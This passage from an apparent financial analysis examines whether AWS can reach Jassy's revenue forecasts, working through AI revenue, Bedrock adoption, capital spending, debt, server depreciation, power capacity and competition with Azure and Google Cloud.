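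If the cloud's share did rise from 5% in 2021 to 15% in 2026, it gained two percentage points a year. At that rate, the proportions would take 35 years to flip. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster. Cloud spending grew from about one-nineteenth of on-premises spending to about one-sixth over those five years, and if that ratio keeps growing by the same percentage each year, the flip will take about 14 years. That is within Jassy's range, though the calculation relies on two rounded figures that he may not have worked out in the same way.

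To reach $600 billion, AWS needs another $416 billion a year above its current run rate, and the share of new cloud spending it must win depends on how fast companies move. If total IT spending stays at $4 trillion, about $800 billion of yearly spending would move to the cloud by 2036 on the slow path, and AWS would have to collect 52 cents of every dollar that moved. On the fast path, about $2.1 trillion would move, and AWS would need only 20 cents of each dollar. It now collects about 31 cents of every dollar spent on the cloud, assuming the cloud is 15% of the $4 trillion.

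When companies move out of their own data centres, only part of what they spent there becomes cloud sales. Jassy promotes the cloud partly as a way to lower operating costs, so a customer that spent $10 million on its own systems may pay a cloud provider much less. The remainder labelled "on-premises" also includes services, such as outside technical support, that a company may keep buying after it moves. The largest part of the public cloud market in Gartner's forecast was finished software that customers use over the internet, and AWS earns money from such software only if its maker runs it on AWS.

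Cloud Wars pointed out that when Jassy put the cloud at less than 5% of spending, other cloud sellers were estimating that customers had already moved 15% or 20% of their workloads. If those estimates were right, less was left to move than the spending figures suggested.

The systems still to be moved may be the hardest, such as mainframes, the large central computers where many banks and insurers still keep their main records. Jassy said in October that customers were now moving mainframes that people had long believed would always stay on site. AI may be helping here too. By February, customers had used AWS Transform, a tool that automates much of this work, to analyse 1.8 billion lines of mainframe code, CRN reported. Analysing old code is only an early step in replacing it, but it may help because companies often put off these projects when nobody on staff still understands the program.

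### How much of AWS's growth came from AI

AWS's run rate rose by about $45 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $169 billion. AI revenue at least doubled over that year, to more than $25 billion by Amazon's account. If it was $25 billion, AI accounted for $12.5 billion to $25 billion of the rise (28% to 55%), and other services accounted for the remaining $20 billion to $33 billion.

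AI probably contributed less than the top of that range, because the top figure would require AWS to have had almost no AI revenue in mid-2025. AWS already had a multibillion-dollar AI business in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). But Jassy told an analyst in July that AI revenue was "well over" $25 billion, which would raise AI's share of the growth.

Amazon has not fully defined "AI revenue". Its published version of Jassy's July remarks lists AI customers' purchases of ordinary processors and storage among the benefits to its non-AI "core" services, so a lab that rents ordinary processors to test a model's answers seems to add to non-AI revenue. If a retailer replaces an old search program on rented servers with a model on Bedrock, core revenue falls and AI revenue rises, even if the retailer's bill stays the same.

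AI revenue also includes sales to the labs, so it doesn't measure ordinary companies' demand. Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing from all suppliers in the second quarter. If AWS received between a quarter and three-quarters of that, Anthropic was paying it at a rate of $6 billion to $17 billion a year. Subtracting that from AI revenue of $25 billion leaves $8 billion to $19 billion from everyone else, or somewhat more if part of Anthropic's payments counted as core revenue. Even $19 billion is only about 11% of AWS's run rate.

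The next table shows how fast AI revenue would have to grow for AWS to reach each of Jassy's forecasts in ten years. It starts from the second quarter's run rates, $144 billion for core services and $25 billion for AI.

| Yearly growth in core services | Core run rate in 2036 | Yearly AI growth needed for $600bn | Yearly AI growth needed for $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $235bn | 31% | 41% |
| 10% | $373bn | 25% | 38% |
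| 15% | $583bn | none | 33% |

If core services grew by 15% a year for a decade, they would come close to $600 billion on their own. They grew by at least that much in the latest year, so AWS could meet the March forecast with only modest AI sales. But for AWS to reach the $1 trillion estimate, AI revenue would have to grow by about a third or more every year for ten years in all three rows, to between $417 billion and $765 billion. The labs' present contracts are far smaller than that.

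The two kinds of revenue are also linked, since agents use ordinary computing and some companies move to the cloud because they want AI. If companies adopt less AI than Jassy expects, AI revenue will fall short and core growth will probably slow too, moving AWS towards the upper rows of the table.

### What Bedrock's growth shows

Bedrock is the best place to look for demand from ordinary companies. Hundreds of thousands of customers use it, according to Amazon, and more joined in the first half of 2026 than in the two years after its launch. They spent more on it in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.

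If a service's sales more than double every quarter, each quarter's sales will exceed all earlier sales combined, so that last comparison doesn't require a sudden leap. CRN reported that spending on Bedrock rose 60% in the last quarter of 2025. For spending in the second quarter of 2026 to exceed all earlier spending, it must have grown by at least 87% a quarter in the first half of 2026, assuming a steady rate. It would then have been at least 3.5 times as high as in the last quarter of 2025.

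Amazon said Bedrock had a run rate of several billion dollars at the end of 2025. If that meant at least $2 billion, customers were spending on it at a rate of at least $7 billion a year by mid-2026. Amazon may record less as revenue, because model makers receive part of what customers pay for their models.

Amazon reported in October that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock had risen nearly sevenfold. That is closer to what Jassy needs to show, since these are large, established businesses. But the Fortune 500 includes technology companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Salesforce, and a few of them could account for much of the increase. Amazon gave no dollar figure, and a sevenfold rise from $100 million would mean far less for AWS than one from $1 billion.

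The nearly 17-fold rise in Bedrock's token volume is a poorer guide to how many companies have adopted AI, because token volume can rise sharply when existing customers switch from chatbots to agents. A chatbot may answer a question with a few hundred tokens, while an agent that rereads a long contract at every step may use hundreds of thousands on one task.

None of these figures separates the middle of the barbell from the cost-saving end. A bank could run both its customer-service bot and its payment system on Bedrock, and Amazon would report their use together. But Jassy acknowledged in October that enterprises have barely begun to use inference at scale, so much of AWS's current inference revenue must come from the labs, popular AI applications and a fairly small group of other heavy users.

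### How many companies use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The figures also cover companies that have never bought anything from AWS. Adoption is concentrated in industries that already work mainly with software and text, such as computing and publishing, where the share is above 60%.

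The Census figure measures how many businesses use AI, not how much they spend on AWS. A restaurant that asks a chatbot to write its menu could count as much as a bank with thousands of agents, and most small firms would never buy much cloud computing. Some businesses that use AI may pay AWS nothing, because they subscribe to a chatbot that runs in another company's data centres. So a survey share of 25% does not mean that AWS's AI revenue will grow fourfold, or that it can't grow more than that.

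McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is harder to reconcile with Jassy's account than the Census figure is. Companies can pay for experiments for a few years, but they are unlikely to multiply their AI spending for a decade unless it eventually raises profit.

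Still, the McKinsey share could stay flat while AI became much more valuable to the companies already benefiting from it. A firm that saved $1 million last year and $50 million this year would give the same answer both times. Some benefits may never appear as profit, because competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers. In that case, a company might have to keep paying for AI just to match its rivals' prices.

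The surveys and Bedrock's growth are consistent if a minority of companies is using AI much more heavily while the rest have barely begun. Heavy use by that minority would be enough to keep AWS growing quickly for the next few years, but reaching $1 trillion would require many of the other companies to follow.

### The PGA Tour

The PGA Tour, which runs men's professional golf tournaments in the United States, has made both changes Jassy expects. It used to truck its own servers from one golf course to the next, where staff assembled them for the week and then took them apart. When it opened a new headquarters about five years ago, it moved its ball-tracking system, media archive, website and app to AWS, Gerut reported.

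The tour added AI later, and now uses Bedrock to produce about 150 player profiles for betting in roughly nine minutes. At the 2025 Players Championship it introduced short written commentary on every shot, and in 2026 it launched a fully automated broadcast that uses the tracking data to choose cameras and graphics. These are products for fans, so they belong in the middle of the barbell. David Provan, who oversees the tour's digital systems, said "it's OK if everything doesn't use AI".

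AWS sponsors the tour, so the tour has a reason to speak well of it. Its history still shows how having data in AWS can lead a customer to use Bedrock. But it is not evidence that companies leave their own servers because of AI, since the tour had moved before it began using AI in this way.

It also shows how little some uses of AI may cost. The commentary consists of two sentences on each of the 32,000 shots in a tournament. Suppose, for illustration, that the commentary on each shot takes 2,000 tokens, including the data and instructions the model reads, and that AWS charges $10 per million tokens. A tournament would then cost $640, and 40 tournaments a year about $26,000. AWS would need nearly four million such customers to earn $100 billion a year. Automated broadcasts and agents that work for hours should use far more computing, so AWS's revenue from the middle will depend heavily on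 how many companies find a use for them.

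## Whether the spending pays back

Amazon has to build data centres before it knows how many companies will use them heavily, and in 2026 it spent so much on them that its free cash flow turned negative. Jassy expects servers to earn back their cost in about three years and then produce cash for several more. The negative cash flow does not prove him wrong, because a fast-growing business can spend more than it takes in for years even if all its investments eventually pay off. But his case depends on how much each server earns and how long it stays useful, and Amazon gives only rough averages for both.

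### Spending and cash flow

D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's capital spending was about $128 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) announced a $200 billion plan for 2026 and said it expected strong long-term returns. The $20 billion that Jassy added in July covers higher prices for memory and other parts, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026), so it buys little extra computing. This added spending will lower the return unless AWS can pass the cost on to customers. In October, according to 鲍, Jassy kept the plan at $220 billion but said spending would rise significantly in 2027.

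Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third. Its plan for the year leaves only about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, less than two-thirds of what it spent in the third, so Amazon could easily exceed the plan. Some of the third quarter's jump may have come from paying for property and equipment received earlier. In its July results, Amazon (2026) reported that the amount it owed for property and equipment it had already received rose by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year.

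The next table gives totals for the twelve months to each date. AWS's margin is for the latest quarter only.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net capex | Free cash flow | AWS operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7bn | $115.9bn | $14.8bn | 34.6% |
| December 2025 | $139.5bn | $128.3bn | $11.2bn | 35.0% |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $147.3bn | $1.2bn | 37.7% |
| June 2026 | $161.4bn | $169.0bn | −$7.6bn | 39.4% |
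| September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | 38.6% |

Amazon's operations brought in 29% more cash than a year earlier, but its capital spending rose 82%. AWS's margin rose four percentage points over the same year. The margin had fallen from 39.5% at the start of 2025 to 32.9% a quarter later, so the rise only returned AWS to its earlier profitability.

Free cash flow will probably stay negative in 2027. If cash from operations grows by 29% in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach about $232 billion, only 5% more than this year's planned capex. Amazon would then have to raise capex by less than 5% to avoid another outflow, but Jassy has promised a significant increase. If capex rose by 25%, to $275 billion, the outflow would be about $43 billion.

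Amazon's free cash flow also excludes its investments in other companies. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items in the first half of 2026, much of it probably on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Borrowing

Amazon has borrowed heavily to pay for this spending. Amazon (2026) reported raising $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter, and by June the total for the year was $67.0 billion. The long-term debt on its balance sheet nearly doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the company's total debt at more than $225 billion in June, which probably includes leases.

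Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July and told bankers then that it did not plan to borrow again in 2026, according to 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026). Two months later it sold £4.25 billion of bonds (about $5.8 billion), its first in sterling, according to Sunil's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (2026). On 1 December it announced another $13 billion. These sales bring its long-term borrowing for the year to about $111 billion, not counting any loans it has drawn since June.

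The December bonds are convertible, so investors can exchange them for Amazon shares. Amazon had not sold any convertible bonds since 2000. They pay only 0.75% interest and convert at $341.23 a share, 30% above the price on the day of the sale, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. The interest rate understates Amazon's cost of borrowing. Investors accept the low rate because they will profit if the shares rise far enough, and Amazon is spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the cost to existing shareholders.

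Amazon has also arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys and can draw the money between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026). These dates suggest that Amazon expects to need outside money for at least another year. Until now, it had mostly avoided the more inventive financing that some rivals use. AWS head Matt Garman said the company was working with partners to balance some of its cash flow while it expands faster.

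Investors became less eager to lend to Amazon as the year went on. They ordered 3.2 times as many bonds as the company was selling in March, but only 2.5 times as many in July. Bank of America said the July bonds had the worst performance of any new bonds from a large cloud company since Meta's in October 2025.

Even so, Amazon can comfortably afford its debt. Interest cost it $1.3 billion in the second quarter, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier, but that was only about 5% of its operating profit. It had $123 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June.

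Amazon's future obligations have grown faster than its debt. At the end of September, the company had committed to $883 billion of future payments, 36% more than three months earlier and more than twice the level of a year before. That is well above AWS's $578 billion backlog, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $883 billion covers the whole company and revenue from Amazon's stores will help pay for it. The total also includes interest, rent and equipment orders. At the end of 2025, for example, Amazon's commitments included $96.4 billion for leases that had not yet started, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*.

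### How AWS expects to recover the money

Jassy divides AWS's spending into data centres and the equipment inside them, because the two earn money on different schedules. AWS pays for a data centre about two years before it starts earning money, but expects to use it for at least 30 years. It buys servers and networking equipment only months ahead, but they last five or six years.

*Amazon 2Q26* (techstock01, 2026) quotes Jassy as saying on the July call that servers and networking equipment take "a little less than 3 years to break even" on average. Most AI customers sign for at least five years, so a server that has paid for itself can earn money for another two or three years under a contract already signed.

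The three-year payback does not include the cost of the data centre building. Suppose every $100 of servers needs $50 of building, and the servers earn $175 over five years after running costs. The first set of servers earns $75 more than it cost, which pays for the building and leaves $25. AWS can then fill the same building with new servers, and each new set makes $75 without another $50 up front. Jassy expects a data centre to hold five or six generations of servers, which is why he thinks the later generations will be more profitable.

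That argument is sound, but investors should not give the later generations too much weight. At a 9% cost of capital, $75 received in 20 years is worth about $13 today. AWS may also have to refit older buildings, because newer AI servers tend to need more power and cooling. A data centre will be valuable in 2046 only if customers still want that much computing there.

Amazon has been through a smaller version of this cycle. In the April letter to shareholders, Jassy recalled that capital spending also reduced free cash flow when AWS first grew quickly. At a planning meeting in 2014, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS went on to provide most of Amazon's profit. Weak cash flow can therefore come before good returns, but Amazon did not then depend on two AI labs for such a large share of its signed contracts.

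### How good investments can drain cash

Amazon could lose cash every year even if all its servers paid off. Suppose a batch of servers costs 100 and returns 35 a year for five years, starting the year after purchase. The 35 is what remains after electricity, staff and other running costs. The batch breaks even after 2.9 years, close to Jassy's average, and returns 175 in total, equivalent to earning about 22% a year.

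If the company buys 50% more servers every year, in the second year it receives 35 from its first batch but spends 150 on the next, so it loses 115. In the third year it receives 87.5 from two batches and spends 225, a loss of 137.5. The loss keeps growing as long as purchases do, and would reach 298 in the sixth year. An outsider who saw only the total could not tell whether the servers were paying off.

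The results change once purchases stop growing. In the table, the company buys the same number of servers every year after the fifth. The third column shows the results if each batch keeps returning 35 a year, and the last column shows them if the return falls by 20% a year as the servers age.

| Year | Spent on servers | Cash flow if returns stay level | Cash flow if returns fall 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
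| 1 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 150 | −115 | −115 |
| 3 | 225 | −138 | −145 |
| 4 | 338 | −171 | −194 |
| 5 | 506 | −222 | −274 |
| 6 | 506 | −45 | −143 |
| 7 | 506 | 98 | −50 |
| 8 | 506 | 222 | 19 |
| 9 | 506 | 321 | 65 |
| 10 | 506 | 380 | 89 |

With level returns, cash flow turns positive in the seventh year, and by the tenth the company has recovered everything it had lost. Jassy described this pattern in his April letter, writing that cash flow suffers while capex grows much faster than revenue and recovers once revenue grows faster, according to Amazon's published extract.

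Falling returns make the investment much weaker. A batch of servers that costs 100 returns 35 in its first year, then 28, 22.4, 17.9 and 14.3, or about 118 in total instead of 175. It takes 3.8 years to break even and earns the equivalent of less than 7% a year, below the 9% that investors might get elsewhere. The gain of 18 also has to cover the data centre. If the building cost 50 for every 100 spent on servers, AWS would need nearly three generations of servers to pay for it.

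The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first five years, when both companies lose more cash every year. In the third year, their losses differ by only 7. By the tenth year, the company with falling returns makes less than a quarter as much cash as the other, and it would not recover its early losses until about the twentieth. Amazon's 2026 accounts are therefore not enough to settle the argument, because so many of its AI servers are still new.

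If Jassy's average break-even time of just under three years holds for the servers Amazon is buying now, it rules out this exact version of falling returns. But returns could still fall after a stronger start. A batch costing 100 that returned about 43 in its first year and 20% less each year after that would also break even in 2.9 years, yet return only 143 over its life. A quick break-even is good news, but it is weak evidence of how much the servers will return in their fourth and fifth years, when AWS is supposed to make its profit.

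AWS's five-year contracts are the best protection against falling returns, if they fix the price and the customer can pay. Amazon also expects Trainium to reduce what it pays for servers, which would let prices fall further before returns suffered.

### How long AI servers stay useful

The depreciation in Amazon's accounts depends on how long the company estimates its servers will last. A longer estimate lowers this year's depreciation and raises this year's profit without changing how much cash Amazon has spent.

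In 2024, Amazon lengthened the expected life of its servers from five years to six. It partly reversed that change in 2025, cutting its estimate for some equipment from six years to five. The cut reduced net income that year by $1.0 billion, according to Amazon's annual accounts.

Critics of the industry's accounts argue that even five or six years is too long to depreciate AI chips over. A server can keep running for that long and still lose most of its value, because newer chips do the same work for less. Amazon expects Trainium4 to be widely available less than two years after Trainium3 began shipping. AWS also has a limited supply of electricity, so if a new chip does three times as much work with the same power, AWS gives up potential sales by keeping an old one running.

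If the critics are right, AWS's reported profits are too high today, and it will have to replace its servers sooner than planned. The table shows how much the servers' lifespan matters. It assumes, as before, that they return 35 a year for every 100 they cost, and that they are worth nothing at the end of their lives.

| Useful life | Total returned per 100 spent | Equivalent yearly return | Yearly depreciation on $100bn of servers |
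|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 105 | 2% | $33.3bn |
| 4 years | 140 | 15% | $25.0bn |
| 5 years | 175 | 22% | $20.0bn |
| 6 years | 210 | 26% | $16.7bn |

Servers would barely earn back their cost in three years, so nearly all the profit comes after that. A fourth year would be enough for a respectable return. Amazon has gone back and forth on whether servers last five years or six, but that difference matters much less.

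The effect on reported profit could be large too. Cutting the useful life of $100 billion of servers from five years to three would add $13.3 billion a year to depreciation. If AWS used all of those servers, its operating margin would drop by about seven percentage points at its current sales. Amazon had spent $172.5 billion on its servers and networking equipment by the end of 2025, though some of that equipment serves its stores and some is already old.

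Amazon replies that its customers still want the older machines. Jassy said in July that AWS has "a strong track record" of finding ways to use equipment for longer without making the service worse. In October he told investors that AWS was charging more for short-term capacity on earlier Trainium chips than in the first half of the year. Orders for the previous generation of Graviton chips had doubled in a quarter, even after Amazon released a newer one.

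Rising prices for old chips are strong evidence that the chips are not obsolete yet. The price increases also contradict the assumption that returns fall by 20% a year, at least for now. But AWS is short of capacity, and customers who can't get the newest chip will pay more for an older one. If supply catches up with demand, customers will have less reason to accept old chips, and the prices of old chips would probably fall first.

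Customers can also move old chips to easier work. A lab might train a new model on the latest servers and use three-year-old ones to answer simple requests, for which speed matters less. Graphics processors and Trainium have not been in heavy use long enough for anyone to know how much customers will pay for them in their fifth and sixth years, and AWS installed most of the relevant servers in 2025 or later.

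### Why margins look good while cash runs out

Because depreciation lags behind spending, AWS's margin reflects only a small part of Amazon's recent spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's capex was $53.1 billion, while depreciation and similar charges were $20.0 billion. *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter* (Jadeja, 2026) notes that the cash outflow worried shareholders more than the record margin reassured them.

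Some of the spending has not yet reduced Amazon's reported profit. Amazon starts depreciating a data centre only when it is ready for use, and at the end of 2025 it had $71.7 billion of construction in progress. Its property and equipment grew by 25% in the first half of 2026, to $446 billion after depreciation. Depreciation in the second quarter was 31% higher than a year earlier, while AWS's sales were 37% higher. Depreciation will grow faster as more of the new buildings and servers come into use.

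Amazon's managers warned investors in October 2025 that AWS's margin would keep fluctuating because of depreciation from AI spending (VectorShift, 2025). The margin has risen since then, which counts in Amazon's favour because depreciation was already growing quickly.

As a rough calculation, suppose AWS brings $150 billion of new assets into use in 2027, of which $100 billion is servers with a five-year life and $50 billion is buildings with a 30-year life. These would add about $22 billion a year to depreciation. If AWS's sales grow by 40%, or about $70 billion, the added depreciation would take 31 cents of every extra dollar. To keep its present margin of 38.6%, AWS would have to cover electricity, staff and every other cost of the new sales with the remaining 30 cents.

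AWS's AI business could be much less profitable than its older services without this being clear from its current overall margin. AI accounted for only about 15% of AWS's sales in the second quarter, and Amazon does not publish a separate margin for it. As a hypothetical example, if AWS earned 42% on its older services and 20% on AI, its overall margin would be 38.7%, almost exactly what it reported in the third quarter. If AI made up half of sales at those same margins, the overall margin would be 31%.

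Jassy says AI is becoming more profitable. In July he described its margin as "a little bit ahead" of where the core cloud business had been at the same stage, CRN reported. By October he said the margin was improving much faster than the core business's had, despite expensive memory and heavy depreciation. He has not disclosed the margin, so investors can't tell whether it has risen from, say, 5% to 15% or from 20% to 30%. They can only watch whether AWS's total margin holds up as AI becomes a larger share of its sales.

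### Why $600 billion in sales would not be proof

The value of $600 billion in annual sales to shareholders depends first on AWS's operating margin. At its current margin, AWS would earn an operating profit of about $232 billion a year on those sales. At a 15% margin, it would earn $90 billion, about a quarter more than its current annual rate of $71 billion, on more than three times the sales.

Amazon can win business for AWS by cutting prices, or by building more data centres than it can use profitably. Either would bring AWS closer to $600 billion in annual revenue but leave shareholders worse off.

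A fair test would compare the extra profit with the extra money Amazon spent to get it. Jassy had expected AWS to reach $300 billion without the AI boom, so only the other $300 billion would come from it. At a 20% margin, those sales would earn an extra $60 billion a year before tax, a 9% return on about $670 billion of extra investment. If the additional data centres and servers tied up more money than that, Amazon would have done better to stay smaller. At a 10% margin, the limit would be about $330 billion, only one and a half times what the company plans to spend in 2026.

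Those limits apply only to money still tied up in equipment and buildings. Amazon's total spending over ten years could be higher, because AWS will have recovered the cost of many older servers by then. Amazon does not report how much of its capex AWS would have needed anyway, so outsiders can't do this comparison exactly. They can judge better once capex growth slows. If every batch of servers pays as Jassy describes, free cash flow should recover within a couple of years of that slowdown, as it does in the example with level returns.

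AWS might also miss Jassy's forecast, reaching only $500 billion, and still earn a good return if Amazon saw demand weakening in time and bought fewer servers. Cutting back on data centres would be harder, because Amazon has to commit to them much earlier.

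## Whether AWS can build fast enough and keep its share

Jassy said in July that he expected AWS's shortage of capacity to last through 2027, CRN reported. For now, AWS's sales depend on how quickly it can add buildings, electricity and chips. The advance bookings he described for 2027 and 2028 don't include EC2, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*.

*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are also short of capacity. This gives AWS some protection, because a customer it turns away may not find room elsewhere. It also means the company that builds fastest is likely to gain market share.

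### Why capacity is counted in gigawatts

A data centre's electricity supply limits how many servers it can run, and is much harder to change than the servers. Cloud companies therefore measure their sites, and many of their largest contracts, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts).

AWS's sites draw 1.14 watts for every watt their computing equipment uses, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. A site that draws a gigawatt therefore has about 877 megawatts for computing. Cooling uses most of the rest.

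Jassy told investors in October 2025 that capacity "consists of power, data center and chips", Digital Commerce 360 reported. AWS can't earn revenue from power alone. It needs all three in the same place, so a late delivery of any one can leave the other two idle.

ServerNews' *AWS пытается удержать свою облачную корону, наращивая мощности ЦОД* (2026) reports that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, including 1.2 in the last quarter. AWS does not publish its total power capacity, but Jassy said in his April letter that it expected to double that total by the end of 2027. Counting from the end of 2025, that is growth of 41% a year, almost exactly the sales growth he expects in 2027. AWS could therefore meet the first year of his projection without earning more from each gigawatt. He has not given a similar power target for 2028, when he expects sales to grow by another 40%.

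To double its power capacity in two years as planned, AWS will have to build faster than it did in 2025, when it added 3.9 gigawatts. Cleanview's *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026), based on permits, regulatory filings and satellite images, puts the capacity of Amazon's operating data centres at 13.9 gigawatts in the US alone. Doubling that on schedule would mean adding at least 7 gigawatts a year.

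### What limits new capacity

Amazon told investors in 2025 that "the single biggest constraint is power", according to TipRanks. A large data centre needs a grid connection, and the grid needs enough power stations and transmission lines to supply it. Where these are missing, they can take longer to build than the data centre.

Amazon has sometimes avoided this problem. Cleanview reports that Amazon built the world's largest data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, in two years without any new power plants. But Amazon has another 44 gigawatts of data centres under development in 16 states, more than three times what it operates in the US now. Energy companies are building 17.5 gigawatts of gas plants to serve Amazon, which also plans to build some power plants itself. Cleanview warns that a few transmission lines could "make or break" Amazon's plans.

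Amazon also has contracts for 25.6 gigawatts of carbon-free electricity in the US. The contracts could supply fewer data centres than that figure suggests, because wind and solar farms produce full output only some of the time. Amazon's 3.1 gigawatts of nuclear power are better suited to servers that run day and night.

AWS has had more success in shortening construction. It says it can now bring a new data-centre room into service in about a year, down from 30 months, because factories assemble about half of the electrical and mechanical equipment while builders work on the site. Faster construction should also make overbuilding less likely, since AWS can wait longer before committing to a room, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a transmission line.

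AWS also gains 750 megawatts a year at existing sites, without new grid connections, by changing how it routes power and places customers' work on servers. That is about a fifth of the capacity it added in 2025.

Chips are the next constraint. AWS is installing one AI accelerator every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. It added roughly 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity while receiving the 2.1 million or more chips that Amazon reported for the year to April. That is a little under two kilowatts per chip, including the ordinary servers, storage and cooling that share the supply. At that ratio, installing 2.25 million chips a year would take about 4.2 gigawatts of new capacity annually. Newer accelerators tend to draw more power, so AWS could use up its new capacity without installing many more chips.

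AWS plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of an earlier commitment of more than one million, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Nvidia are dramatically expanding their AI partnership*. One million a year would be a little under half the rate at which AWS now installs chips, and Trainium would have to supply most of the rest. But Amazon said in 2025 that new chip generations sometimes arrive late and that factories sometimes produce fewer working servers than expected. Memory is also scarce, which has already raised Amazon's costs.

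Local opposition is harder to solve with money. In October 2026, Amazon pledged more than $1 billion to areas near its own sites in response to this opposition, which Duprey (2026), in *Amazon Is Spending Another $1 Billion on AI Data Centers*, called a threat to its backlog that chips can't solve. In November, DCD reported that communities across the US had voted in moratoria, limits and other restrictions on data centres. Amazon was again promoting its community and environmental work in December as opposition rose, according to Moore (2026), in *We are part of a community*. The pledge equals about 0.5% of Amazon's capital spending for 2026, so it would be cheap if it prevented even short delays. But if a county bans new data centres for two years, AWS can't build one there during that time, whatever Amazon offers.

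### How much power $600 billion would need

The power AWS needs to add the remaining $416 billion in annual revenue depends on how much each gigawatt brings in, which can be roughly estimated in several ways.

The lowest estimate of AWS's annual revenue per gigawatt comes from OpenAI's contract. If OpenAI spreads its additional $100 billion over about eight years and spends it all on its two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, AWS will receive about $6 billion a year per gigawatt.

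AWS's present business earns more per gigawatt. Dividing the $184 billion by Cleanview's 13.9 gigawatts gives about $13 billion, but that is too high because the revenue is worldwide and the power is only in the US. If a quarter of AWS's capacity is abroad, the average is about $10 billion. Amazon's stores also use some of the same data centres, which raises AWS's true figure.

The highest figure covers only sales of Anthropic's models through Bedrock. The research firm SemiAnalysis put these at about $26 million per megawatt in early 2026, or $26 billion per gigawatt (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*). AWS keeps only part of that money, so $26 billion is an upper limit.

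The table assumes that AWS's existing sites go on earning $184 billion and that new sites supply the rest by late 2036.

| Yearly revenue per new gigawatt | New power for $600bn | Average per year | New power for $1tn | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | 69 GW | 6.9 GW | 136 GW | 13.6 GW |
| $10bn | 42 GW | 4.2 GW | 82 GW | 8.2 GW |
| $13bn | 32 GW | 3.2 GW | 63 GW | 6.3 GW |
| $26bn | 16 GW | 1.6 GW | 31 GW | 3.1 GW |

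If AWS earns $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, it could reach $600 billion by building at about the pace it managed in 2025. Power would be a serious obstacle only if new capacity earned much less than existing capacity, as the OpenAI contract suggests it might. The 44 gigawatts Amazon is developing in the US, if all are completed, would be enough in every row of the table except the first.

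Reaching $1 trillion in annual revenue is much harder. At $13 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, AWS would have to add 6.3 gigawatts a year to get there in ten years, or about 12.6 gigawatts a year to get there in five. The five-year pace is more than three times what AWS added in 2025.

The estimate that AWS would need 32 gigawatts of new power to reach $600 billion shows only the rough scale, because revenue per gigawatt won't stay fixed at $13 billion for a decade. Better chips raise it by doing more work with the same electricity, while price cuts lower it. If it rose 3% a year at old and new sites alike, AWS would need 20 gigawatts of new power, and if it fell 3% a year, AWS would need 48.

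### AWS against Azure and Google Cloud

AWS has the largest sales of the three big cloud providers and the slowest growth. In the second quarter of 2026, it grew by 37%, against 43% for Microsoft's Azure and 82% for Google Cloud, according to Tunguz. The next table uses third-quarter sales from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) and June backlogs from *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026).

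| Provider | Sales, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Sales added over the year | Backlog, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0bn | 39% | $13.0bn | $496bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | $10.8bn | $678bn (all Microsoft commercial contracts) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $15.5bn | $514bn |

Jassy has often pointed out that AWS grows from a higher base, as Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* noted in 2025. His arithmetic is right. AWS grew 39% by adding $13.0 billion to $33.0 billion, but the same increase would have been 86% growth for Google Cloud, which started from $15.2 billion. The argument still holds when AWS is compared with Azure, which grew faster but added fewer dollars.

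AWS no longer adds more revenue than Google Cloud. Each added about $11 billion in the second quarter, and Google Cloud added $2.5 billion more than AWS in the third. If both kept growing at their latest rates, Google Cloud would overtake AWS in about 13 months. Google Cloud's 103% growth is unlikely to last that long, but if it slowed to 60% and AWS grew at 40%, Google Cloud would still catch up in about three years.

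Part of the difference is that Google and Microsoft get a larger share of their cloud revenue from AI than AWS does, and AI revenue is growing faster than the rest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that AI made up 36% of sales at Google's main cloud platform in early 2026, 27% at Azure and 10% at AWS. As AI becomes a larger share of AWS's sales, its overall growth should speed up even if its AI business keeps growing at the same rate.

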